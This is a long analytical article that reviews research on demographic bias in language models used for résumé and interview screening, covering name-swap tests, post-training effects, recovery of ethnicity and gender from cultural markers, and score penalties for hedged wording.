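A model can respond to names and still show a gap near zero. GPT-5.4-mini's decision differed within 1,775 of the 24,024 race pairs, or 7.4%, with 871 favouring the White-coded name and 904 the Black-coded one. Some of these differences may be noise that remains even at temperature zero. Black-coded names may also help in some jobs and hurt in others. Gao and colleagues report no repeat runs of the same profile, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

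They suggest that models first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality, citing OpenAI's sequence of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14, but the other companies' models don't follow this path. The newest model in the table, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, and two Llama models released four months apart differ by almost three points.

Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour White-coded names tend to favour men, and take this as a sign of a common cause. That relationship depends on one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the race and gender gaps in the table is 0.31 across the 13 models with both results, but −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

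The format of the test limits how far the results apply to hiring software. The models gave one-word answers, without scoring against a rubric or writing an assessment. The researchers also switched off the GPT-5 models' reasoning, the intermediate working that some models produce before answering. GPT-oss-120b's results also look unstable. It answered "yes" for 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests drew on the same job postings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

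### How firm is the starting point?

The claim of a reversal needs evidence that earlier models favoured White applicants and men. In Gao and colleagues' data that evidence comes entirely from GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model released before 2024, and other researchers got different results from GPT-3.5:

| Experiment | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answer "yes" or "no" to a short profile | Favoured White-coded names | Favoured men |
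| An and colleagues | Score a résumé from 0 to 100 | Black women higher and Black men lower than White men | Favoured women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Summarise a long application, then rate it from 1 to 5 | Favoured minority applicants | Favoured women |

Gaebler and colleagues used a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, so differences between versions could explain part of the disagreement. They can't explain all of it, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé tests of the same June 2023 version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none.

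Gaebler and colleagues' sample also included Claude 2, Claude Instant and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, and the models they tested still generally favoured women and minority applicants. The table of 14 models is good evidence that newer models given this prompt slightly favour Black-coded names and women, but much weaker evidence that models before 2024 generally did the opposite.

### Choosing between two people

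The advantage for women is larger in some experiments that make the model choose between applicants. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models pairs of documents, one about a man and one about a woman. The test was a **forced choice**, meaning the model had to pick one of the two applicants rather than declare a tie. The two documents differed in content, so Rozado presented each pair twice, swapping the names and gender labels the second time.

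In twelve scenarios, the models decided who should get something desirable, such as a promotion, a university place or a mortgage, and they chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When Rozado removed the line stating each person's gender and left only the names, the figure fell to 54.1%. *Fragile preferences*, a study of how the order of options affects models' choices, found a similar rate of 54.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

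In another 12 scenarios, the chosen person would lose something, such as by being laid off or evicted. The models chose men 51.3% of the time in these scenarios, close to parity. A general tendency to pick women's names would have made women the more frequent choice here too, while a general tendency to benefit women would have led the models to choose men more often than they did.

Race had much less effect. The models chose White people slightly less often in the desirable scenarios when race was stated, but chose all four groups about equally often when given only names. This is more like the null results in Gao and colleagues' table than the result for Llama 3.1 8B, though the tests differ too much for a close comparison.

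The 12.8-point difference between selection rates of 56.4% and 43.6% shouldn't be compared directly with a 2-point gap in callbacks. When a model must choose between two nearly equal applicants, even a slight preference can decide the outcome, whereas a model judging them separately could advance both. Only a few of Rozado's scenarios concerned employment, none was an initial job application, and language models wrote all the documents. The results show that models can treat men and women differently when choosing between them, but not how large the effect is in résumé screening.

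### Did later training reverse the bias?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model. In **post-training**, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and often on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful or offensive replies.

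Gao and colleagues propose that pretraining gave models a preference for White applicants and men, and that post-training reversed it. In the 2025 version of their study, Gaebler and colleagues hypothesise that post-training caused the advantage they found for women and non-White applicants. This is plausible because developers deliberately train models not to disparage minorities, and a model could generalise this into giving minority applicants higher marks. It would also explain why models from several companies show similar results, since the companies use similar training methods.

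But successive models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else. A better test compares a base model with the post-trained version of the same model. Outsiders can do this for many open models, but not for GPT-3.5-turbo, because OpenAI has not released its base model.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten pairs of models from ten developers. Each model read a job vacancy and two profiles and chose whom to call for interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different race, sex and age. They ran every version 20 times, listing that profile first in half of the runs.

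Post-training raised the selection rate for Black names by about 1.5 percentage points on average, but the average change was close to zero without two models, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. The base version of Gemma 3 selected Black names 7.1 points less often than White names, and the post-trained version selected them 0.2 points less often. The base version of Granite 4 selected Black names 6.5 points less often, and the post-trained version selected them 1.0 point more often. For women, the average increase was 1.1 points, or 0.5 points without the model that changed most.

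These two models are the best evidence for the proposed explanation, since post-training removed their clear preference for White names without creating an equally strong preference for Black names. The average for the other eight models barely changed. The most consistent effect of post-training was to lower the selection rate for older applicants, which fell in eight of the ten models and by 3.6 points on average across all ten. Post-training can therefore make one bias worse while reducing another.

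*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found larger effects. It also compared ten pairs of base and post-trained models in forced choices, but stated each applicant's race, gender and disability status in the résumé rather than using names. The base models selected women about 3% more often than comparable men, and Black applicants about 2% more often than comparable White applicants. After post-training, the figures were about 13% and 10%. These percentages are calculated from the published coefficients. Disabled applicants were already at a disadvantage in the base models, and post-training made it worse.

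Post-training amplified an advantage that women and Black applicants already had in the base models, which showed no preference for White applicants or men. Part of the increase may reflect the models learning to do the task. Base models are poor at following instructions, and in this experiment their choices had almost nothing to do with the applicants' qualifications. Post-training increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, while the advantage grew by 396% for women and 413% for Black applicants. The influence of race and gender therefore grew somewhat more than that of qualifications, but the difference is much smaller than the increase of about 400% suggests.

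The two studies differ on how much post-training affects racial bias, perhaps because one used names and the other stated race outright. Post-training may teach a model to react to the word "Black" but not to the name "Jamal". Rozado's results are consistent with this, since the small difference by race disappeared when he left only names to indicate race.

To show that post-training caused the change between generations, researchers would first need to run the same test on several models from 2023. Some of these, such as Meta's Llama 2, are still available in both base and post-trained versions. If the base models favoured White names and the post-trained versions did not, researchers would then need to find out which part of the training was responsible. A developer could train two copies of one base model on the same examples, except that one copy would not see those about race and gender,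 and then run the name test on both.

Wang and colleagues examined the training data of Olmo 3, which are public. In the safety portion of its post-training data, texts advocating equality for disabled people were 40% less common than texts advocating racial equality. This matches the order of the effects they measured, but they didn't retrain the model with different data, so the match may be a coincidence.

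### What a name leaves unchanged

A test that changes only the name can't detect a penalty for what the answer says, because both versions contain the same answer. A model that took a point off every answer mentioning a gurdwara would pass the test, even though most of the applicants who lost the point would be Sikh.

Most of the experiments also left out the parts of an application where culture would appear. Gao and colleagues' profiles listed education and previous jobs, and An and colleagues' profiles listed education, work experience and skills in a standard format. Bone and colleagues didn't use full résumés either. None of these profiles contained an applicant's own account of an event. Nearly all the racial comparisons concern American groups, except for Rao and colleagues' tests of caste and regional names on Indian transcripts, covered later.

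Gaebler and colleagues used real applications, in the applicants' own words. They removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, then had GPT-3.5 rate the applications again. The selection-rate ratios between the real groups changed relatively little. Some of the remaining differences may reflect qualifications, and others may come from how applicants spoke or what they chose to mention. Researchers cannot separate these causes by changing only the name.

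## What languages, hobbies and volunteering reveal about an applicant

**Anonymisation** means removing names and other explicit identifiers from an application before it is scored, as Gaebler and colleagues did with their teaching applications. The remaining text can still reveal which group an applicant belongs to. For example, an applicant may reveal that she is Malay and Muslim by mentioning that she speaks Malay, dances in a Malay dance group and helps with classes at a mosque.

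### How weak clues add up

Most cultural markers are weak evidence of group membership on their own, because plenty of people outside the group share them, but several together can be strong evidence. Bayes' rule gives their combined strength using each marker's **likelihood ratio**, which is the share of group members who have the marker divided by the share of other people who do. If 30% of a group's members list a certain language and 5% of other applicants do, the ratio is 6.

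Suppose the group makes up 10% of applicants. One applicant lists the language (ratio 6), plays a sport that is three times as common in the group, and has done a kind of volunteering that is twice as common. Bayes' rule starts with the odds that any applicant belongs to the group and multiplies them by each ratio:

odds = (0.10 / 0.90) × 6 × 3 × 2 = 4

probability = 4 / (1 + 4) = 80%

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
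|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Language | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Language and sport | 18 to 9 | 67% |
| Language, sport and volunteering | 36 to 9 | 80% |

On its own, the sport would raise the probability only to 25%, and the volunteering only to 18%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the markers are independent within each group, meaning that a member who has one is no more likely to have the others. If everyone who plays the sport also volunteers at its events, the volunteering adds no information and the probability stays at 67%. The result also depends on the group's size. If the group made up 1% of applicants instead of 10%, the same three markers would give a probability of only 27%.

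A language model can reach much the same guess without doing this calculation, because it has learned from its training text which words tend to occur together. A model that acts on guesses that are 80% likely to be right will still treat one applicant in five as a member of a group they don't belong to.

### How well models recover an applicant's group

**Recoverability** is how accurately a model can identify an applicant's group from the text that remains after anonymisation. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured it in Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They collected 100 job descriptions and left out any that asked for a particular language or ethnicity. For each job, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a résumé with small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that scores could rise as well as fall.

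The researchers then added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups, which they called Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian. One section for a Chinese man listed English and Mandarin, a robotics club, volunteering at an electronics repair group, and building PCs. One for a Malay woman listed English and Malay, an art club, handing out flyers for charity events, and henna art and sewing. Each job also had one résumé without this section, which made 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in total.

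Language models then guessed each applicant's ethnicity and gender. The study measures their accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For Malay résumés, for example, precision is the share of résumés labeled Malay that really are Malay versions, and recall is the share of Malay versions that the model identifies. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1. Averaged over the groups, F1 ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The 32 professionals in Singapore who did the same task did about as well when they saw all the markers, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

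The prompt made high scores more likely by telling the models to make a best guess based on stereotypes and to answer "Unsure" only if a résumé had no markers. The results therefore show what the models can infer when asked, but not whether they make the same inferences while scoring an applicant.

To find out which markers mattered, the researchers removed them from the résumés in stages: first hobbies, then volunteering, then activities and finally languages. Gemini 3 Flash gave these results:

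| Markers left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages only | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Weak clues to an applicant's gender added up, with each extra kind of marker making the model's guesses more accurate. For ethnicity, languages alone were enough. But because languages were always removed last, the table doesn't show how well the model would have done with only activities, volunteering and hobbies.

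Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, identify this gap and address it with an experiment in Australia. Because an employer can easily delete a line that lists languages, they tested whether the rest of a résumé would still reveal an applicant's background. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. Every version had the same language line, "English (Professional proficiency)", and differed only in a passage about community involvement, activities and interests, which suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. The clues came in three strengths: explicit, community-based and subtle.

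Nine open models named the group that the clues were meant to suggest in 75.7% of cases on average, although they could answer "cannot determine". They were always right when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were subtle, the rate ranged from 8.6% for the weakest model to 69.0% for the strongest. A test that uses only obvious markers would show no difference between these nine models, and would provide little information about real applicants whose hobbies and volunteering reveal less.

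Some groups are also much easier to identify than others. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added names, pronouns and a sentence about affiliations to American résumés. For some groups, the sentence also named a language. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended in at least 98.5% of answers. They identified Native American versions in 48% and White versions in only 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. The sentence for White applicants mentioned a university alumni network and local mentoring, which could describe almost anyone. Minority applicants may therefore have to leave out much of what they do outside work to look as neutral as majority applicants, who may have few markers that a model could hold against them.

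### Signals added by the software that writes the résumé

Many applicants now use a language model to write or polish their applications, and the model can add some of these signals itself. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, tested this in German. They combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 names, split evenly between men's and women's names and between German and Turkish ones. Several models each wrote a résumé for every one of the 1,200 combinations.

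The researchers then deleted the names and personal details. German job titles often show gender, so they also merged the male and female forms, changing both *Kaufmann* (salesman) and *Kauffrau* (saleswoman) to *Kauf-mann/-frau*. They trained a simple classifier to predict the gender of the original name from how often each word appeared, and tested it on résumés from profiles left out of its training.

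The classifier correctly identified whether the name was a man's or a woman's for 87.7% of résumés by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 82.5% of those by GPT-4o-mini and 67.0% of those by the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, where guessing would be right half the time. The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which all three models used more often when the name was a woman's. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered word *Fachmann* and Gemini tended to use *Profi*. Merging male and female forms could not remove this signal, because these are different words with nearly the same meaning. The classifier could hardly tell résumés with German names from those with Turkish names, with accuracy between 50% and 52% for these three models.

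The classifier learned from hundreds of résumés labelled with the right answer, an advantage that a hiring model may lack. A language model that reads one résumé at a time might never associate *Fachkraft* with women. But software trained on an employer's past decisions could learn the pattern indirectly. If the employer had rejected more women, words more common in women's résumés would predict rejection. Leininger and colleagues did not test any scoring system, and they warn against treating recoverability as evidence of discrimination.

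### Three routes from a marker to a score

If a marker changes a score, it could do so in at least three ways. Suppose a model gives a lower score to an applicant who volunteers at a mosque.

- **Inference and stereotype.** The model infers that the applicant is Muslim and applies a stereotype about Muslims. Other signs of the same religion should then have a similar effect, and stronger signs should have a larger one.
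- **Direct valuation.** The model rates mosque volunteering below other volunteering because of how its training text describes such activities, without inferring anything about the applicant. The penalty would then apply only to that activity, and would also fall on a non-Muslim who helped there.
- **Job relevance.** The activity gives less evidence of a skill that the job needs. The effect should then vary from job to job, and disappear when the comparison activity shows the same skill.

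Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, offer a way to separate job-relevant effects from the others. They generated 60,884 résumés that reflect real relationships in US population data, such as those between gender, age, education and experience. They then divided the total effect of a protected characteristic on the score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

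The qualifications were education and years of experience, and the proxies were the applicant's name and state. Dividing the effect matters because a penalty can cancel out better qualifications, as in the earlier example of two groups with equal averages. The direct and indirect effects cancelled out this way in 6 of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected characteristic. Qualifications and proxies both affected the score in 53 of the 120.

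Yu and colleagues also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé never stated the protected characteristic, and conclude that the models inferred it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models could respond only to what was in the résumé. Once the name and everything else in it are fixed, gender can't affect the score. The researchers grouped variables with many categories into broader ones, so the "direct" effect may partly be a name effect that this grouping missed. The method also can't distinguish a stereotype from direct valuation, because both can affect the score through the same proxy.

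Better evidence for inference comes from an experiment that changed the model's internal processing. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés, saying that the applicant was an active member of a university's "Alumni Tech Network". Half of the comparison used Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and the other half used Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White and of broadly similar standing. The models favoured the applicants from the historically Black universities.

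A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing race. While the model processed the résumés, they moved its activations to the midpoint of that direction so that it could no longer easily distinguish the groups. This significantly reduced the gap between universities, even though the direction came from texts other than the résumés.

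If Howard's reputation alone explained the preference, removing information about race should have made less difference. The result is therefore good evidence that the models inferred race and used it. It isn't conclusive, because the removed direction may also capture other things associated with race in the texts. The preference was for Black applicants, so inferring race doesn't necessarily harm a minority.

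### Who gained and who lost in Singapore

Tan and colleagues used 18 models to test whether their markers changed decisions as well as guesses. In one setting, a model compared each marked résumé with the unmarked one for the same job and could choose either or declare a tie. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. These are the average win rates across the 18 models:

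| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by men | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| Mostly done by women | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Balanced | 0.648 | 0.608 | 0.593 | 0.580 |

In the other setting, the model scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100. The researchers recorded how often each group had at least one résumé with the top score for the job, ties included. They then ranked the eight groups within each model. Chinese men ranked highest on average in both settings. Indian applicants ranked lowest in the direct comparisons, and Malay women ranked lowest in the scoring. In the scoring, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. In the direct comparisons, Chinese and Caucasian men still ranked above the women in their groups, but Malay and Indian women ranked above the men in theirs. The models' rankings agreed moderately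 to strongly, with values between 0.42 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

Rankings don't show how large the differences are. When the models gave only a score, no group's average was more than 2.3% above or below the model's overall average, which is about 1.6 points for a model that averages 69. The top-score measure makes such differences look larger. If one résumé scores 86 and the other forty score 85, only one of the eight groups gets the top score. On average, a group got the top score in about 30% of jobs.

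The study compares these results with an ideal win rate of 0.5 and an ideal top-score rate of 100%. Both ideals assume that the markers are irrelevant to the job, in which case all 41 résumés for a job deserve the same score. But every group in the table has a win rate above 0.5, so on average the models preferred applicants with some languages and activities to an applicant with none. A human recruiter might do the same, and this preference doesn't show how the models treat ethnicity. The gaps between groups are more informative, but they count as bias only if each group's markers are equally useful to an employer.

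Seven of the ten Chinese sections give the applicant a leadership role or a rank, such as club president, team captain or sergeant. Three of the ten Caucasian sections do, along with one of the ten Indian sections and none of the Malay ones. Ranking the groups by these counts gives nearly the same order as ranking them by win rate. An employer could reasonably value leadership, so part of the Chinese applicants' advantage may come from these titles.

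Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some markers, such as a robotics club, may suggest relevant skills. But they think suitability for particular jobs is unlikely to fully explain the ranking of the ethnic groups, because the order is much the same in all three types of job. This check can't rule out leadership as an explanation, since leadership is useful in most jobs. The rank of Chinese men did depend on the type of job. They ranked first in 15 of the 18 models for gender-balanced jobs, but in only 4 for jobs mostly done by women.

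The most useful check left out activities, volunteering and hobbies, so the résumés differed only in the languages they listed, and leadership titles couldn't explain the results. Four of the smaller models compared these résumés with unmarked ones for 98 jobs. The version listing Chinese languages had the highest win rate with all four models. The gap between the best and worst language groups was 13.3 percentage points for GPT-5-mini but only 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

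Job relevance might still explain the preference for Mandarin. About 74% of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could help an employee talk to customers and colleagues even when the advertisement doesn't ask for it. Repeating the test for jobs that need little conversation, or in a country where few people speak Mandarin, would help to show whether the models favour the language because it is useful at work or because of who speaks it.

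### Asking the model for its reasons

Models did not judge more fairly, on average, when they had to explain their answers. Tan and colleagues ran both settings twice, once asking only for the decision or score and once asking for two or three sentences of explanation first. With explanations, the average gap between the best and worst groups grew slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 in the direct comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in the scoring, on a scale from 0 to 1.

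These increases are too small and uneven to show that explanations make bias worse. The gap grew in nine of the 18 models in the direct comparisons and in ten in the scoring, and shrank in the rest. Win rates moved further from 0.5 in 12 models, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The evidence supports only the conclusion that asking for reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias.

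Changing the instructions made little difference either. When the researchers told four models to give identical candidates identical scores, the average gap fell from 0.067 to 0.061. The models may not have treated the candidates as identical, since the résumés differed.

A model's explanation is also poor evidence of what influenced its decision. In experiments by Karvonen and Marks, models justified biased decisions in neutral terms, without mentioning race or gender. A recruiter who reads such an explanation could easily conclude that the applicant's background played no part.

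### When a model can recover a group but doesn't use it

Chen and Xiao also had their nine models score the Australian résumés against the job descriptions. The models could often name the applicant's group, but any effect common to the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most models also recommended every applicant for the shortlist, whatever the markers suggested. (The same study compared résumés in pairs, and those results depended heavily on whether the models could declare a tie.)

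This is the clearest evidence that a model's ability to infer an applicant's background doesn't prove that it uses that information. A model may infer that an applicant is probably Vietnamese without this affecting its score. Keita and colleagues found something similar in the United States. The models they tested identified four of the six groups almost perfectly, but differences in suggested salaries between racial groups were not consistent across models.

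The Australian result doesn't show that the models were fair to every group. A penalty for one minority and a bonus for another could cancel out in a common effect, and the order of the groups changed from model to model. The base résumés were also very strong, meeting all the essential requirements and 80–90% of the desirable ones, and bias may matter more for borderline applicants. As with GPT-3.5's scores in An and colleagues' experiment, a small average difference could also include larger losses for a few people.

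The Australian and Singaporean results would be compatible if models reward particular skills and titles more than they penalise ethnic groups. In Australia, the language line was identical and the markers had almost no effect on scores. In Singapore, the markers included languages and leadership roles, and group averages differed by a point or two in some models. But the two studies used different models, groups and jobs, so comparing them can only suggest this explanation. A direct test would give every group the same leadership roles and compare scores from the same models with and without the language line.

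### Universities, class, religion and caste

A university can signal ability, wealth and race at the same time. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) changed the names and universities on real résumés and had 12 models, released up to 2024, score how well each résumé matched a job. The universities were Ivy League, historically Black, women's or little known. Changing the university affected scores in more occupations than changing the name did. The share of occupations affected rose from 20% in Meta's Llama 3 to 40% in Llama 3.1.

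Graduates of more prestigious universities did not always score higher. Llama 1 scored graduates of historically Black universities above Ivy League graduates, although it barely distinguished suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. GPT-4o scored graduates of Ivy League, women's and historically Black universities almost identically. Even Llama 3.1's average scores for the three groups differed by no more than about 0.03 points on a ten-point scale. An effect can therefore appear in many occupations and still be too small to change many decisions.

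Evidence on social class is more indirect. Sociologists have long treated hobbies as signs of class, and *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) draws on that research to list activities typical of the upper class, including golf and sailing. Some of the Caucasian sections in the Singapore experiment mention sailing or horse riding, so they may suggest wealth as well as ethnicity. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) names elite universities and unpaid internships as further signs of class. It couldn't measure the effect of these signs because its data on real applicants recorded only gender and race or ethnicity.

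*FairCoder* (2025) did find a consistent preference by class in coding tasks that involved judging people. Every model gave lower scores to students who were the first in their family to attend university than to those whose parents had advanced degrees. The test concerned university admissions and stated the parents' education outright, so it doesn't show that models infer a modest background from a hobby.

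Tests that isolate the effect of religious volunteering are largely missing. The hiring test in *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of bias against Muslims, signals religion only through the applicant's name. The Singapore experiment includes religious volunteering. Three of the ten Malay sections mention a mosque, and four of the ten Indian sections mention a temple or a Hindu procession, while none of the Chinese or Caucasian sections mentions religion. But the Malay and Indian sections also differ from the others in language, sports and leadership roles, so the experiment can't show how much the mosque or temple mattered. A counterfactual pair that changed only the place, from a mosque to a church or a community centre, would measure that effect.

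Research on caste, the hereditary social ranking found in India and some other countries, has also relied mostly on names. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found that surnames associated with different castes had little or no effect. Rao and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they changed the caste suggested by names on Indian interview transcripts. However, Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often.

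These null results may partly be due to many surnames being poor indicators of caste. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested whether models could infer social groups from names. In the state of Bihar, where many surnames are specific to one caste, Gemini correctly identified 93.3% of people from the Scheduled Castes, the official term for groups historically treated as untouchable. Names in Rajasthan had fewer consistent markers, so a name test there might find no bias simply because the model couldn't tell people's caste.

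Personal details can reveal an applicant's caste more reliably than a surname. *Making the Elite* (2022), a study of human hiring for elite jobs in India, argues that employers usually can't tell caste from an application but often learn it in personal interviews, when applicants talk about their backgrounds. It cites experiments with educated urban Indians in which such details signalled caste almost perfectly, while surnames, faces and dialects did not. Interview transcripts that a language model scores could contain the same details, and a bias test that changes only applicants' names would miss their effect.

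## How the wording of an answer changes its score

An applicant's background can show in how they phrase an answer as well as in what they mention. One applicant might write, "I explained the delay and he calmed down," while another writes, "I think I sort of explained the delay, and he seemed to calm down." Researchers have rewritten answers to create pairs like this one, which describe the same event in different words, to test how much wording affects the score.

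### Hedged and confident answers

**Hedging** means softening a statement with words such as "I think", "perhaps" or "sort of". In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested how hedging affects scores in simulated interviews for software engineers. They collected 100 common interview questions in ten categories, including problem solving, teamwork and time management. For each question, they prepared a hedged and a confident answer, using GPT-4o to change the style, and checked by hand that the content matched.

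In each interview, a model received ten random questions and rated the answers from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth. It did this once for the hedged answers and once for the confident ones. It then reread each set alongside its own ratings and decided whether the candidate should advance, advance with reservations, or not advance. Seven open models each completed 20 interviews in each style, with these average scores:

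| Model | Hedged | Confident | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 2.83 | 3.24 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 2.86 | 3.39 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.55 |
| Command R+ | 2.65 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2.80 | 3.44 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.44 | 3.74 | 1.30 |

(The paper prints 3.89 for Phi-4's confident answers, but only 3.39 fits the overall average and the gap of 0.53 that it gives elsewhere.)

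Across the seven models, hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident answers 3.276, so hedged answers scored 20.3% lower. The abstract gives the penalty for hedging as 25.6%, which is too high. That figure is roughly how much higher confident answers scored than hedged ones, since the gap of 0.666 points is 25.5% of 2.610.

The models also recommended "do not advance" or "advance with reservations" more often after hedged interviews, which shows that the gap in ratings was large enough to matter. The researchers' code used a score of 3.0 as the threshold for advancing. All seven averages for hedged answers are below that, and six of the seven averages for confident answers are above it. The recommendations aren't separate evidence of bias, because each model had access to its own lower ratings when it decided.

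The models' written comments followed the same pattern. In a sample of 11 interviews in each style, Llama 3.3 70B praised the clarity of eight confident candidates and no hedged ones. It credited seven of the confident candidates with at least a basic technical understanding, but only two of the hedged ones.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and four have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the penalty may be quite different in the models employers use now.

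### Did only the style change?

Some of the published examples differ in content as well as style, so a model could prefer either answer in a pair for reasons unrelated to hedging. Asked how they balance several projects, the hedged candidate replies, "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact", and adds that they keep track of deadlines. The confident candidate begins, "I use task management tools, set clear priorities". Only the confident answer mentions a tool, and only the hedged answer mentions deadlines or explains how the candidate sets priorities.

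The answers are also very short, often one or two sentences. The models' evaluations mentioned missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. Kharchenko and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that both versions were about equally detailed. The high rates also show that the models had little to judge apart from style. In a 300-word answer with a full example, a few hedges might matter much less.

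In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers gave five models a factual question, the correct answer and a reply to mark as right or wrong. They added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to some replies without changing the facts. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct replies in their plain form but only 47.8% when they expressed uncertainty. For Llama 3 70B, the figure fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges marked replies on whether they were correct.

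This is good evidence that a model can mark down a correct answer just for sounding unsure. Plain statements did best, and adding phrases such as "very confidently" also lowered Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate, to 90.1%, which suggests that models don't simply score more confident wording higher.

The larger Llama model was the less sensitive of the two in this test, whereas Llama 3.3 70B had by far the largest penalty in the interview test. This may be because style can affect the score more when a model rates an interview without a correct answer to check the reply against, as it has in this test.

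### Attempts to remove the penalty

Kharchenko and colleagues tried three remedies. First they added an instruction not to mark answers down for hedging, which reduced the average gap from 0.666 to 0.596 points. Next they also gave the models three example pairs that deserved equal ratings and asked them to explain their scoring. The average gap fell to 0.516, but the gap grew for two models, from 0.645 to 0.725 for Gemma 2 and from 0.550 to 0.635 for Llama 3.1 8B.

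The third remedy was fine-tuning, or training a model further on a specific task. The researchers trained the models to give both versions of an answer the same score, and the average gap fell to 0.228 points. The paper reports a reduction of about 66%, but that figure compares different sets of models. The researchers lacked the computing resources to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, which had the largest gap, and Command R+. The other five models started with an average gap of 0.551 points, so their gap fell by 59%.

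Even that figure could be misleading, because a model that gave every answer a 2 would have no gap. The published results for fine-tuning cover only the gaps between styles, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned models still scored good answers higher than poor ones.

### From hedging to gender

Kharchenko and colleagues present hedging as a sign of gender. They cite a 2020 thesis by Olof Arnell, which found that women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in job interviews and men used 20.32. If models penalise hedging, this difference should lower women's scores, but it is only 1.78 hedges per 1,000 words, far less than the difference between the two versions in the experiment.

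A rough calculation illustrates how much this matters. Three of the hedged answers that the researchers publish as examples contain 50 words and three hedges between them ("mainly", "I think" and "try to"), or 60 per 1,000 words. The confident versions contain none. If the other answers are similar and every hedge costs the same:

cost of one extra hedge per 1,000 words = 0.666 / 60 = 0.011 points

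gap between women and men = 1.78 × 0.011 = 0.02 points

A penalty of two-thirds of a point for heavy hedging therefore produces a gender gap of one-fiftieth of a point. If individual applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and half of the men pass, about 48.4% of the women would pass, a selection-rate ratio of 0.97.

The result changes if models penalise only some hedges. According to the same thesis, women used more hedging verbs, which include "I think", than men did (10.95 against 6.96 per 1,000 words). Men used slightly more hedging adverbs and modal verbs such as "might". In the three sample answers, "I think" appears once in 50 words, or 20 times per 1,000. If phrases like this caused the entire penalty, the gender gap in scores would be 3.99 / 20 × 0.666 = 0.13 points. About 39.5% of women would pass, and the selection-rate ratio would be 0.79, just below the four-fifths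 threshold.

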